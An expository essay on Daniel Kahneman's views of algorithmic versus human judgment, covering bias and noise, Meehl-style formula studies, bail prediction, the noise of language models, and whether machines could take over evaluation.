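# Daniel Kahneman on artificial intelligence and algorithmic judgment

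## From biases to noise: the background to Kahneman's views

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was a psychologist who studied how people form judgments and where they go wrong. Around 1970, he and Amos Tversky began the research on mental shortcuts that made them famous, and in 2002 Kahneman received the Nobel Prize in economics for bringing this kind of psychological research into the field. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) presented the work to general readers. His last book, *Noise* (2021), written with the former management consultant Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, covered random variability in human judgment, a different fault from the ones he had studied with Tversky.

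Kahneman came to believe that algorithms should replace human judgment wherever they can. He used "algorithm" to mean any fixed rule that turns information into a judgment, from a two-variable formula to a neural network. He told a conference in 2017 that he saw no task that machines would be unable to learn, and he found the prospect fascinating and frightening.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut to a usable answer. Kahneman and Tversky started the heuristics and biases program, which studies the predictable errors that such shortcuts produce. Their first study, in 1969, examined how researchers chose the number of subjects for an experiment. Kahneman discussed it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), written with Gary Klein, a psychologist who has spent his career studying expert intuition and admires it. The article reports that the participants were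 sophisticated methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, and that they still chose badly when they relied on intuition.

At the time, most psychologists attributed errors in judgment to motive, holding that people believe what suits them. Kahneman and Tversky treated these errors more like optical illusions, a comparison Kahneman explained to Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* (2023). Distant mountains look blurred, so people take blur as a sign of distance, which works very well on most days. But mountains look nearer than they are on an exceptionally clear day and farther away in fog. Anyone who knows how the cue works can predict when it will mislead.

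His favorite example of the same thing in judgment was an invented student called Julie, who is about to graduate from university and read fluently when she was four. In *Memories of a summer with David Rapaport in 1960, and possible sequelae*, Kahneman (2019) asked a room of clinicians for her grade point average on a scale that ends at 4. A number comes to mind at once, usually near 3.7. Kahneman's explanation is that people form a rough idea of the percentile at which a four-year-old reader is precocious, then give the grade average at the same percentile. They answer the easy question of how impressive her early reading was instead of the hard question of what her grades are.

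A statistician would start from the average student, at about 3.2, and move away from that only as far as the evidence allows. Early reading reveals little about university grades, so the best guess is about 3.3. The rule behind this is short:

best guess = average + r × (matching guess − average)

Here r is the correlation between reading age and grades. Kahneman gave no value for it, but his figures imply about 0.2, since 3.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.3. The intuitive answer treats r as if it were 1. Nobody can check either estimate against Julie's actual grades. Research supports the claim that people match percentiles, and the conclusion that their answer is too high follows from the statistics.

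Kahneman called the two ways of arriving at a number System 1 and System 2, labels he took from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is automatic, effortless thinking, such as answering 2 + 2. System 2 is deliberate, effortful thinking, which most people need for 17 × 24. He warned that these are not two parts of the brain. He told Duke that he did not believe in two agents in the mind and that the difference was more of a continuum. He wrote as if there were two characters because readers find characters easy to think about. He also called it "nonsense" to describe System 2 as the rational one. Skill depends mostly on System 1, and people make plenty of mistakes while reasoning slowly.

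The labels System 1 and System 2 fit machines only loosely. At the Council on Foreign Relations' 2017 event *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*, the presider asked him whether a future program for evaluating business proposals would work like System 1 or System 2, and he answered "in a way, neither". In 2023 he told Duke that AI resembled System 1, since it worked by association and could not do proper logical reasoning. AI systems have since become capable of such reasoning.

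### The army interview

Kahneman's distrust of unaided intuition predates his work with Tversky. In the mid-1950s, as a lieutenant in the Israeli army's psychology branch, he assessed candidates for officer training. Kahneman and Klein describe his powerful sense that he was getting to know each man and could predict how he would do. Results from the training school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he was just as confident about the next case. He named this the illusion of validity.

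His boss also gave him a new book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who had compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas nearly always did better. Kahneman was about 22, and the army had just told him to design an interview for combat recruits. (He gave the year as 1955 in one account and 1956 in another.) Until then, interviewers had chatted with a recruit, formed an impression and given a score. Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote a set of factual questions for each. The interviewer had to score each trait before going on to the next, and was not to think about how good a soldier the recruit would make.

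The interviewers were furious. One told Kahneman, "You are turning us into robots." So he offered a compromise. They would follow his method, and once they had all six scores, they would close their eyes and rate how good a soldier the person would be.

A few months later the army had performance data to compare with the scores. The new interview clearly beat the old one, which Kahneman had expected. He had not expected the closed-eyes rating to predict as well as the average of the six traits, and to add information of its own. The army adopted a formula that gave the two equal weight:

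final score = ½ × (average of the six ratings) + ½ × (closing intuitive rating)

This is his own recollection of results from more than sixty years before, and he gave no figures. The lesson he drew was to delay intuition, not abolish it. He told Duke that people in an ordinary interview form an impression within minutes and spend the remaining time justifying it. An impression formed after six separate scores can draw on them. He recommended basically the same procedure for decisions in *Noise*.

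It is not entirely clear how much of this belongs to the heuristics and biases program. The 2009 article traces the program's skeptical attitude to Meehl. Ten years later, in his talk to the clinicians, Kahneman called the work on biases and Meehl's work "two quite separate developments", and said that Meehl had influenced him directly. The difference matters for his views on AI because Meehl compared people with a formula that could take over their job, whereas the Julie problem compares them with a statistical standard.

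### Bias, noise and the error equation

In his last decade Kahneman liked to treat judgment as a form of measurement, with the person as the instrument. Like any instrument, a person makes errors. Bias is the average of those errors, and noise is their variability.

Suppose that five people guess Julie's grade average as 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 4.0, and that it turns out to be 3.3. The guesses average 3.7, so the bias is 0.4. They scatter around 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is the noise. The usual overall measure of inaccuracy is the mean squared error: square each person's error, then take the average. Here that gives 0.20, and it splits exactly in two:

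mean squared error = bias² + noise²

0.20 = 0.16 + 0.04

Squared error can always be split into bias and noise. Each person's error is the shared bias plus that person's deviation from the group average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, but the deviations add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes in the average. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview by Nesterak, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" and yet extremely important. It means that cutting noise improves accuracy by the same amount whether the bias is large or small. It also means that random errors do not cancel out, so an insurer that charges one client too much and the next too little has made two mistakes.

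Noise is more practical to study than bias because an organization can measure its noise even in cases where it will never learn the right answer. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, illustrates this with a shooting target seen from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. A viewer can see how widely the shots scatter without being able to tell whether they are off target.

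The book's main concern is system noise, the variability across an organization whose members ought to agree. The excerpt cites a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Occasion noise is variability in one person's judgments. When researchers asked software developers on two different days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Some system noise arises because some people are more severe overall than others. Kahneman was more interested in what he called pattern noise, as when one judge is consistently harsh on fraud and another on violence.

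### Why he turned from bias to noise

Kahneman's shift in emphasis from biases to noise came late and began with an insurance company. He had about 50 of its underwriters read the same realistic cases and set a premium for each. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he described measuring their disagreement by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $9,500 and $10,500 differ by 10%, which is about what the company's executives expected. The actual figure was around 50%, equivalent to premiums of $7,500 and $12,500. Among the people who estimated the cost of claims, it was 58%.

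The size of the number impressed him, as did the fact that nobody in the company had suspected it. His explanation was that people assume they see a case as it is, and so expect a competent colleague to see the same thing. *Noise* (2016), an article in Harvard Business Review, had the same message five years before the book.

Kahneman concluded in 2018 that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" as assessors of risk. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It measured how much premiums varied for the same case, and 50% is a lot. But if one client's premium should be ten times another's, underwriters who disagree by half can still tell the two clients apart. To judge whether their work was worthless, we would need to know how widely the cases differed and how closely the premiums followed the real risk.

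Kahneman said in 2018 that it was hard to tell whether there was more noise or more bias, and that he was certain only that people had "overestimated" bias at the expense of noise. By 2021 he suspected that noise was often the more severe of the two. He thought people overlook noise because bias makes a better story. A bias has a cause, and people can recognize it in a single decision, such as the rejection of a woman because she is a woman. Noise is variation across decisions, so one decision alone can't reveal it.

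In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman said that an idea as big as noise deserved 20 years of research before a book, but that he was 80 when it came to him. He acknowledged that a fair amount of the book's advice on reducing noise was speculative.

### What follows for machines

Noise gave Kahneman a simpler argument for algorithms than bias had. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same case, so it has no noise. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same case unless someone switches the randomness off. Kahneman's work on bias and his work on noise both measure people against statistical rules, which a machine can follow.

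None of this shows that any particular machine judges better than people do. A rule that predicts a grade average of 4.0 for every early reader is free of noise, but its squared error for Julie is 0.49, more than twice that of the five guessers. A rule that ignores early reading and predicts 3.2 for everyone has a squared error of 0.01 for her. Removing noise still leaves bias, which someone has to measure for each algorithm and each task and compare with that of the people who do the job now.

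### The defense of intuition

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that the program judges shortcuts by the wrong standard. He argues that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which people use it, an idea he calls ecological rationality. A shortcut that looks like a bias in the laboratory may therefore be sensible in everyday life. When the future is uncertain and data are scarce, a rule that uses one or two cues can predict better than an elaborate model, because the elaborate model also fits chance patterns in past data.

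Kahneman accepted more of Gigerenzer's view than their quarrel suggests. He and Tversky had written in 1974 that heuristics are in general "quite useful", and to the end he described biases as side effects of mental operations that mostly work well. He disliked Gigerenzer's starting point, which he summed up in Walker's *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries* as the assumption that whatever people do must be good, since otherwise they would not be doing it. He granted that it had led Gigerenzer to productive research and put his own preference down to taste. The summary is unfair to Gigerenzer, who argued that heuristics work well when they suit their setting. On machines, though, the two were closer than they sound, because a simple heuristic that is written down and applied every time is an algorithm in Kahneman's sense. Gigerenzer's argument is an objection to complicated models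 much more than to rules.

Klein's challenge was more concrete. He had studied fire commanders who chose the right course of action without comparing options, and his colleagues had studied nurses who spotted infections in premature babies before blood tests came back positive. Over several years, he and Kahneman tried to work out when to trust such intuitions, and they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition, but individual share prices and long-range political events do not, so experience with them builds confidence without skill.

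Bad feedback can be worse than none. The article retells the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his predictions by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

An expert's confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is sound, because skilled and baseless intuitions feel the same to the person having them. A professional title is no guide either, since most professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at sensing fraud.

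From the same analysis, Kahneman and Klein concluded that algorithms should outperform people in two kinds of environment. The first has weak cues, and people miss faint regularities and apply them inconsistently. The second is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains in airports, and people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, a practiced expert may do well. Kahneman also accepted Klein's list of conditions for building an algorithm: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a stock of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and circumstances that are unlikely to change. Both men thought people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, though they cited evidence that human operators become passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

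## The case for replacing noisy judgment with algorithms

Kahneman and Klein had named particular environments in which formulas should beat experts. *Noise* makes a broader claim: people are so inconsistent that rules of nearly every kind predict better than they do. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree with each other about the same case, and an expert who sees it twice may disagree with himself.
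2. Where they ought to agree, this variation is error.
3. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same case, so it removes that error.
4. Even a crude rule will therefore often be more accurate than the experts, as long as it doesn't add larger errors of its own.

Whether disagreement counts as error depends on the task. Two different forecasts of the same event can't both be right, but there is no true value for a prison sentence. Kahneman objected to inconsistent sentencing because it is unfair. On his podcast *People I (Mostly) Admire* in 2021, the economist Steven Levitt said that if he deserved five years, he wouldn't much mind a system that sometimes gave three and sometimes seven. Kahneman asked him to imagine a judge who sets a sentence and then holds a lottery that adds or subtracts a year or two. He thought few people would accept that, and that real courts already work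 much the same way.

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, objects that the book defines noise as unwanted variation and so avoids the question of which variation is unwanted. It asks why the lenient judge should count as noisy and not the average one. Noise is the spread of the whole group's sentences, so measuring it doesn't single out the lenient judge. But the objection has some force, because a rule that gave everyone the average sentence would eliminate noise and might still be too harsh.

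Kahneman was more guarded in the book he wrote with Sibony and Sunstein than he was on his own. They write that "simple rules that are merely sensible typically do better than human judgment," and that their goal is to improve human judgment, not to displace people. In 2017, Kahneman advised a conference to replace humans with algorithms "whenever possible". He later told Frueh that algorithms are noise-free and easier to improve than people. He called the idea that only algorithms are biased "ridiculous".

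### Formulas against experts

The evidence begins with Meehl's 1954 book, which Kahneman's boss had given him in the army. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the information in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. The rule was at least as accurate in every study. Meehl later wrote that this shouldn't have surprised anyone, since nobody at a supermarket checkout guesses the total by looking at the groceries when the clerk can add it up.

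By 2000, Grove and colleagues had 136 studies to analyze. Experts were more accurate than formulas in no more than 5% of them, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the formulas as almost always "equal to or superior to" the experts. That includes ties, so the record shows that formulas rarely do worse than experts, but not that they usually do much better.

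Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) gave equal weight to graduate students' test scores, their college grades and how selective their college was. The resulting score correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments.

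### The model of the judge

A formula usually needs data on past outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) built one without such data, using the expert's own judgments. The researcher records the expert's judgments in many cases and finds the weights that best reproduce them. The resulting model of the judge captures the expert's usual policy and leaves out the effects of tiredness and distraction.

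Suppose that a judge's policy correlates 0.5 with outcomes, and that the actual judgments correlate 0.8 with the policy. If the leftover variation carries no useful information, then:

judge's accuracy = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

model's accuracy = 0.5

So a copy of the judge predicts better than the judge, though it contains nothing the judge didn't supply. The condition about leftover variation matters. The judge may depart from the policy for good reasons, such as an unusual combination of symptoms, and then the full formula is:

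judge's accuracy = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (correlation of the leftover part with outcomes)

The part of the judge's judgments that the model doesn't explain has a weight of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The judge predicts outcomes as accurately as the model if that part has a correlation of about 0.17 with outcomes.

Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had used patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to try to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. He had hospital diagnoses for all 861 patients. The typical psychologist's judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on.

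That is a small gain, and Goldberg's figures show why. The typical policy had an accuracy of 0.31, and the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.77 with it. If the part of their judgments that the policy didn't capture had been worthless, their accuracy should have been about 0.24, but it was 0.28. They were evidently noticing something real that the policy left out, though not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

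Two other results from the same data are cited less often. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model. A simple formula based on real diagnoses, which added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two, reached 0.44. Modeling the judge is mainly useful when nobody has outcome data and having several experts review every case would cost too much.

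### Random weights

If consistency matters so much, a consistent formula might predict better than expert judgment even with arbitrary weights. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a formula whose seven weights they drew at random, repeating this 10,000 times for each of three groups of candidates. They also tried drawing new weights for every candidate, to imitate a completely erratic judge.

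The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and supervisors' later ratings of job performance. For random weights, it shows the average correlation.

| Group of candidates | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Simple sum | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company (231) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
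| Food retailer, 1980–88 (195) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 1989–99 (421) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

At the financial company, random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the trials, usually by very little. At the food retailer, random weights beat the psychologists in every trial for both groups, and the psychologists did hardly better than the erratic judge.

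The formula was less mindless than "random" suggests. Its weights were all positive, people had chosen seven qualities that plausibly help a manager, and the psychologists had rated the candidates on each one. The formula replaced only the last step, in which the psychologists combined these ratings into one. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to study each psychologist separately, so the low scores reflect differences in severity between psychologists as well as each one's inconsistency.

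Weights matter little because useful predictors tend to overlap. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give the example of two predictors that correlate 0.60 and 0.55 with the outcome and 0.50 with each other. The best possible combination correlates only 0.67 with the outcome. Adding a second predictor to a strong one improves accuracy surprisingly little, and finding the second predictor's ideal weight improves it even less.

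### Bail

Bail decisions are a harder test because the stakes are high and judges make so many of them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model to predict what a defendant would do if released before trial. According to *Noise*, the data covered 758,027 decisions, and the model used the defendant's age, current charge and record. If courts jailed the same number of people but chose them by predicted risk, crime by released defendants would fall by up to 24.7%. Or they could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

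Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone because of behavior in the courtroom that the file doesn't mention. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records therefore show how people whom a strict judge would have jailed behave after release. This makes the comparison much more credible, but the percentages still come from a simulation, since no court followed the model's advice.

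The same data show how noisy the judges were. The most lenient fifth released 83% of defendants and the strictest fifth 61%. Yet differences in overall severity made up only about a fifth of the noise. The rest was pattern noise, meaning that judges disagreed about which defendants were dangerous.

*Noise* also describes a much cruder rule that used only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates, yet predicted flight better than virtually all bail judges. A complicated algorithm can still predict poorly. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with more than 130 variables that US courts have consulted for over a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *Noise* itself reports that two variables are enough to match a tool that uses 137.

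### How much bias a rule can have

The error equation shows how biased a rule can be before it becomes less accurate than human judges. Suppose the judges are right on average but their judgments scatter with a noise of 10. Their mean squared error is 10², or 100. A noiseless rule that is always 6 too high has an error of 36, so it is more accurate than the judges. If it is always 12 too high, its error is 144 and the judges are more accurate. The two are equally accurate when the rule's bias is 10.

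Real rules miss different cases by different amounts, which makes them harder to check. A rule that is 12 too high for half the cases and 12 too low for the other half is consistent and has an average error of zero, but its squared error is still 144. So even if a rule is noise-free and right on average, an organization has to look at its errors case by case, or at least group by group, before approving it.

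### Objections

The oldest objection is that a rule will miss rare but decisive facts. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether people will go to the movies tonight, applied to a man who has just broken his leg. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that people should overrule a model when they have decisive information it couldn't take into account, but not when they have the same information as the model and merely dislike its answer. They add that a model trained on enough data can find many broken legs by itself, for example by learning that people who visit a hospital on their usual movie day rarely go out that evening.

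This is a good rule if people can tell the two situations apart. Yu and Kuncel doubt they can, because red flags make compelling stories and people see too many of them. If an official overrules a formula in ten cases and only one involves a real broken leg, he corrects one prediction and probably makes the other nine worse.

A second worry is that algorithms can discriminate. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, writes that this can happen through inputs that reflect past discrimination or through the choice of what to predict. Kahneman gave Frueh the example of a model that predicts crime but measures it by arrests, which are racially biased. The reply in *Noise* is that algorithms can be fairer than the people they replace. When a large tech company let an algorithm choose which software engineers to interview, its picks were 14% more likely than those of human screeners to get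 a job offer, and were more diverse.

The book reports that the model could jail 41% fewer people of color with no increase in crime. Because the model would jail about 42% fewer people overall, this figure shows that people of color would share the benefit about equally, but it doesn't show that the racial gap would narrow. Kleinberg and colleagues do say that the gains are possible with smaller racial disparities.

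Kahneman went further than his co-authors when he told Frueh that if people define the problem properly, "the algorithm is not going to invent biases". That is too strong, because a model that learns mostly from one group can be less accurate for another even when the problem is well defined. He also argued that bias is easier to see in an algorithm because no noise hides it. This is true if outsiders can test the algorithm, but the company behind COMPAS doesn't disclose the algorithm's variables.

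Other critics say that people have a right to an individual hearing. Kahneman told Frueh that judges in particular see justice as whatever an experienced person decides with full knowledge of the circumstances. The book accepts that some ways of reducing noise harm people's dignity, and says this harm should be weighed against the harm done by the noise. Kahneman's answer to Levitt was that justice requires treating similar people alike. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a defendant may want a person to listen even if listening makes the decision no more accurate. A hearing is also where someone is most likely to bring up a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the algorithm doesn't consider.

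An algorithm can also repeat one mistake in every case. The book's answer is to build a better algorithm, and a consistent mistake is easier to find and correct than a scattered one. But mean squared error does not reflect who bears the errors. Levitt asked about a shop that randomly rounds customers' change up or down, and Kahneman conceded that for a regular customer this is "completely different", because the gains and losses even out. The same is true of someone who applies for 50 jobs. If 50 recruiters judge her noisily, some will probably rate her too highly. If all 50 companies use the same software and it underrates her, none of them will.

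### Objective ignorance

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "objective ignorance" for the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information, and they consider it a larger source of error than bias or noise. When they ask executives how often the job candidate they rated higher of two turns out to perform better, the executives usually say 75 to 85%.

The hiring study suggests that this is far too optimistic. If ratings follow a bell curve, the psychologists' correlations of 0.13 to 0.17 mean that they picked the better of two candidates about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best-fitting weights would raise this only to between 58 and 63%, and even that is too high, because Yu and Kuncel fitted those weights to the same candidates. A gain of a few percentage points would help a company that hires thousands of people, but the formula would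 still be wrong about many of them.

Objective ignorance is therefore a reason to be modest about algorithms as well as experts. But a better test or a richer record can reduce that ignorance. This gives machine learning a second advantage over people, because it can use far more information than they can.

### Where no algorithm is available

Most organizations don't use algorithms for their important judgments, and much of *Noise* is about making people behave a little more like algorithms. The book calls its methods decision hygiene. An organization starts with a noise audit, like the one at the insurance company. Kahneman told Levitt that noise was probably costing that company over a billion dollars a year. The organization then structures each judgment much as Kahneman had structured the army interview.

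Kahneman told Frueh that the "real deep principle" is independence. He compared it to wanting witnesses who haven't talked to each other. He told Levitt about a university where one reader graded an applicant's essay and passed it on with the grade on the front. A psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back so that the next reader wouldn't see it. The staff replied that the university had tried that, but "there was so much disagreement".

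Averaging independent judgments is the method with the clearest mathematics. If four unbiased judges each have a noise of 10, their average has a noise of 10/√4, or 5. Its squared error is 25, which is lower than the 36 for the rule with a bias of 6. Goldberg's psychologists showed the same effect when their combined judgment beat the typical model. But averaging takes four people to do the work of one, and it doesn't reduce any bias they share.

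Kahneman admitted that such procedures can demoralize people and turn into bureaucracy. He thought the most urgent research was testing whether the book's recommendations work.

### Are language models noise-free?

The claim that algorithms have no noise is true of a rule with two variables. The Michigan notice argues that machine learning is different, because the computer derives the rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. That difference alone doesn't make a model noisy, since a conventional risk model, once trained, gives the same file the same score every time. But two teams that train on different samples can produce models that disagree about the same defendant. If a court uses only one of those models, there is no noise among its decisions, but the defendant's outcome still depends on which model the court bought.

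Language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the claim much less well. Even when operators turn off the random choice of words, tiny rounding differences in the hardware may change an occasional word.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem because it remains even when repeated runs give identical answers. The simple bail rule uses only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates, but a language model uses the whole text, so its answer may change with the order of the facts or the style of the officer who wrote the report. Two defendants with the same history can then get different scores, which is what Kahneman objected to in judges. Different language models can also disagree with each other, as two underwriters do.

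None of this makes language models worse than people, who are also sensitive to wording and can't have their randomness turned off. Anyone who wants to use language models for judgments should first run a noise audit, testing the same cases in several wordings, over several runs and on more than one model. Averaging the answers will reduce the noise, and it costs far less than hiring more experts. But a hundred runs of one model aren't equivalent to a hundred independent judgments, because they all share the model's consistent errors.

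## Whether anything is reserved for humans

Kahneman's case against noisy judgment concerns tasks that formulas already do. In September 2017, he took up the larger question of whether any task will always need a person. He was at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference for economists and AI researchers in Toronto to comment on a paper by the behavioral economist Colin Camerer. He admitted that he hadn't understood most of the previous day's talks, discussed the paper briefly, and spent the rest of his time on what machines will be able to do.

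Several versions of the remarks exist. *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019) is a slightly edited text, and Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch* has a rough transcript. Joshua Gans, an economist who co-edited the conference volume, posted a video within days of the talk, in Digitopoly's *Kahneman on AI versus Humans* (2017). The versions mostly agree, but a few differences affect the argument.

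### Machine learning as a source of hypotheses

In *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics*, Camerer (2017) proposed using machine learning to find new variables that influence people's choices. In one of his experiments, two people had ten seconds to agree on how to split a sum of $1 to $6, and only one of them knew the amount. They bargained by moving cursors along a line. A model that used only the cursor movements predicted failed deals about as well as one that used only the amount at stake, and a model that used both did much better.

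Kahneman called this a lovely idea. He said psychologists treat a theory as confirmed if its predictions are statistically significant, even when it explains very little of the variation in the data, and dismiss the rest as noise. Machine learning can search this unexplained variation for variables nobody had thought of. He wasn't sure these would always be interesting, but he hoped some would lead to new theory.

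The search can also fail. Camerer describes a study of how much people would pay for simple gambles. A model with 175 variables predicted no better than prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, which used only two parameters. But all 175 variables came from the same five numbers, the amounts and probabilities in each gamble, so the model had no information about the person's mood or wealth.

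Kahneman was less enthusiastic about Camerer's second idea, that human prediction is like machine learning done badly. Camerer's example was a 1965 study in which clinical psychologists and students read more and more about a man's life and answered questions about his personality. Their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Camerer compared this to overfitting, in which a model with too many variables fits its training cases more closely but gets no better at predicting new ones.

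Kahneman granted the similarity but thought that the processes behind human overconfidence were quite different from those in software. He didn't say how they differ, but a demonstration he gave at a machine-learning conference four years later may offer a clue. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022), he showed a shape that people read as a B between A and C, and as 13 between 12 and 14. People see one reading and don't notice the other. If judgment works the same way, people are overconfident because they are unaware of the alternatives, however few variables they use.

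### No magic

Kahneman told the conference, "Frankly, I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do." His main reason was that the brain is itself a computer. He called it a very noisy and extraordinarily efficient computer made of meat, but said "there is no magic there". He therefore found it hard to imagine that, with enough data, there would still be things only humans could do.

His other reason was AI's short history. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had taken off only eight years earlier, and he asked the audience to imagine the field in fifty years. AI had also progressed faster than people expected. They had thought it would need ten years to beat the best players at the board game Go. He said it took "less by an order of magnitude" in the published text, and eight months in the rough transcript.

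The first reason shows only what is possible in principle. If the brain works by physical processes, then at least one physical system can do everything that people do, and it would be strange if no other could. It doesn't follow that engineers will find out how to build one, that anyone could afford to run it, or that data is what's missing. In *Daniel Kahneman*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he pointed out that children need two or three examples of a thing rather than a million.

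The second reason is an extrapolation from a few years of fast progress. It supports his milder statement that setting limits was "certainly premature" better than a prediction that no limits exist. Kahneman didn't offer fifty years as a forecast, and he ended by saying only that there was not "very much" that computers would never do. He went further in CERN's podcast *Fast and slow AI*, with the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, where he said he found it difficult to imagine why humans should be essential to anything "in the domain of intelligence". That difficulty is weak evidence, as Kahneman knew. He and Tversky had shown that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

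Still, under this argument, anyone who thinks a task is safe from machines has to say which part of it a machine can't do. The argument doesn't cover cases where people specifically want a human to do the task, as when a defendant wants a person to hear the case.

### Choosing for people

One answer at the conference was that machines can predict but people must decide what matters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. A machine can estimate the probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent. The bank also has to know what it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a fraud. If these losses are, say, $10 and $90, it should refuse when

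p × 90 > (1 − p) × 10

which means when *p* is above 10%. If offending an honest customer costs $30, the threshold rises to 25%. Agrawal and colleagues call the work of finding these values "judgment", and they assume that only humans can do it.

Kahneman was probably responding to them when he said that speakers had called this ability judgment, whereas he called it evaluation. He saw no reason to reserve it for humans. He argued that people are so noisy that a program observing someone's choices "will make better choices for the individual". His evidence was the "model of the judge", a model of a clinician's judgments that predicts better than the clinician.

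In the published text, Kahneman says this can be done "with AI", but in the rough transcript he says it is possible "even without AI". *Kahneman on AI versus Humans* (himaginary, 2017), a Japanese blogger's partial transcript, has both phrases. The spoken version fits his evidence better, since the models of clinicians were simple formulas.

But the analogy is incomplete, because researchers could check the clinicians and their models against real diagnoses, while a person's wants can usually be checked only against the person's own choices. Suppose a man orders fish on seven days out of ten and meat on the other three, and a program learns from this to order fish every day. If he always wanted fish and ordered meat by mistake, the program is right ten times and he is right seven. If he ordered meat because he was tired of fish, he is right ten times and the program seven. His orders are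 the same in both cases, so they can't show whether he or the program is right more often.

A better program would take into account what the person ate the day before. Kahneman had just praised this approach in Camerer's paper, which looked for a pattern in variation that others dismiss as noise. But a few minutes later, he dismissed the variation in people's choices as noise.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this variation in 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

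They changed it more often when the choice was hard, which Keswani and colleagues take as a sign that the changes weren't just random. But random noise would produce the same pattern. In a standard model of such choices, the probability of choosing patient A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where *d* is how much more weight the person gives to A's claim than to B's. If *d* is 2, the person chooses A 88% of the time. If it is 0.2, the figure is 55%. So someone whose values never change will still switch often when the patients are nearly tied.

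Another result is harder to explain as noise. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. If answers varied only at random, the model's error rate should have stayed level. Among the least consistent people, it rose over time for three of the four sessions used for training, which suggests that what they cared about was shifting. Other participants gradually relied more on the features that mattered most to them. We can't tell from their choices alone whether they were making up their minds, in which case a program should follow their later answers, or getting tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones.

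Kahneman's claim therefore holds for someone with stable wants and random lapses. For anyone else, the program would at least need the person's reasons as input.

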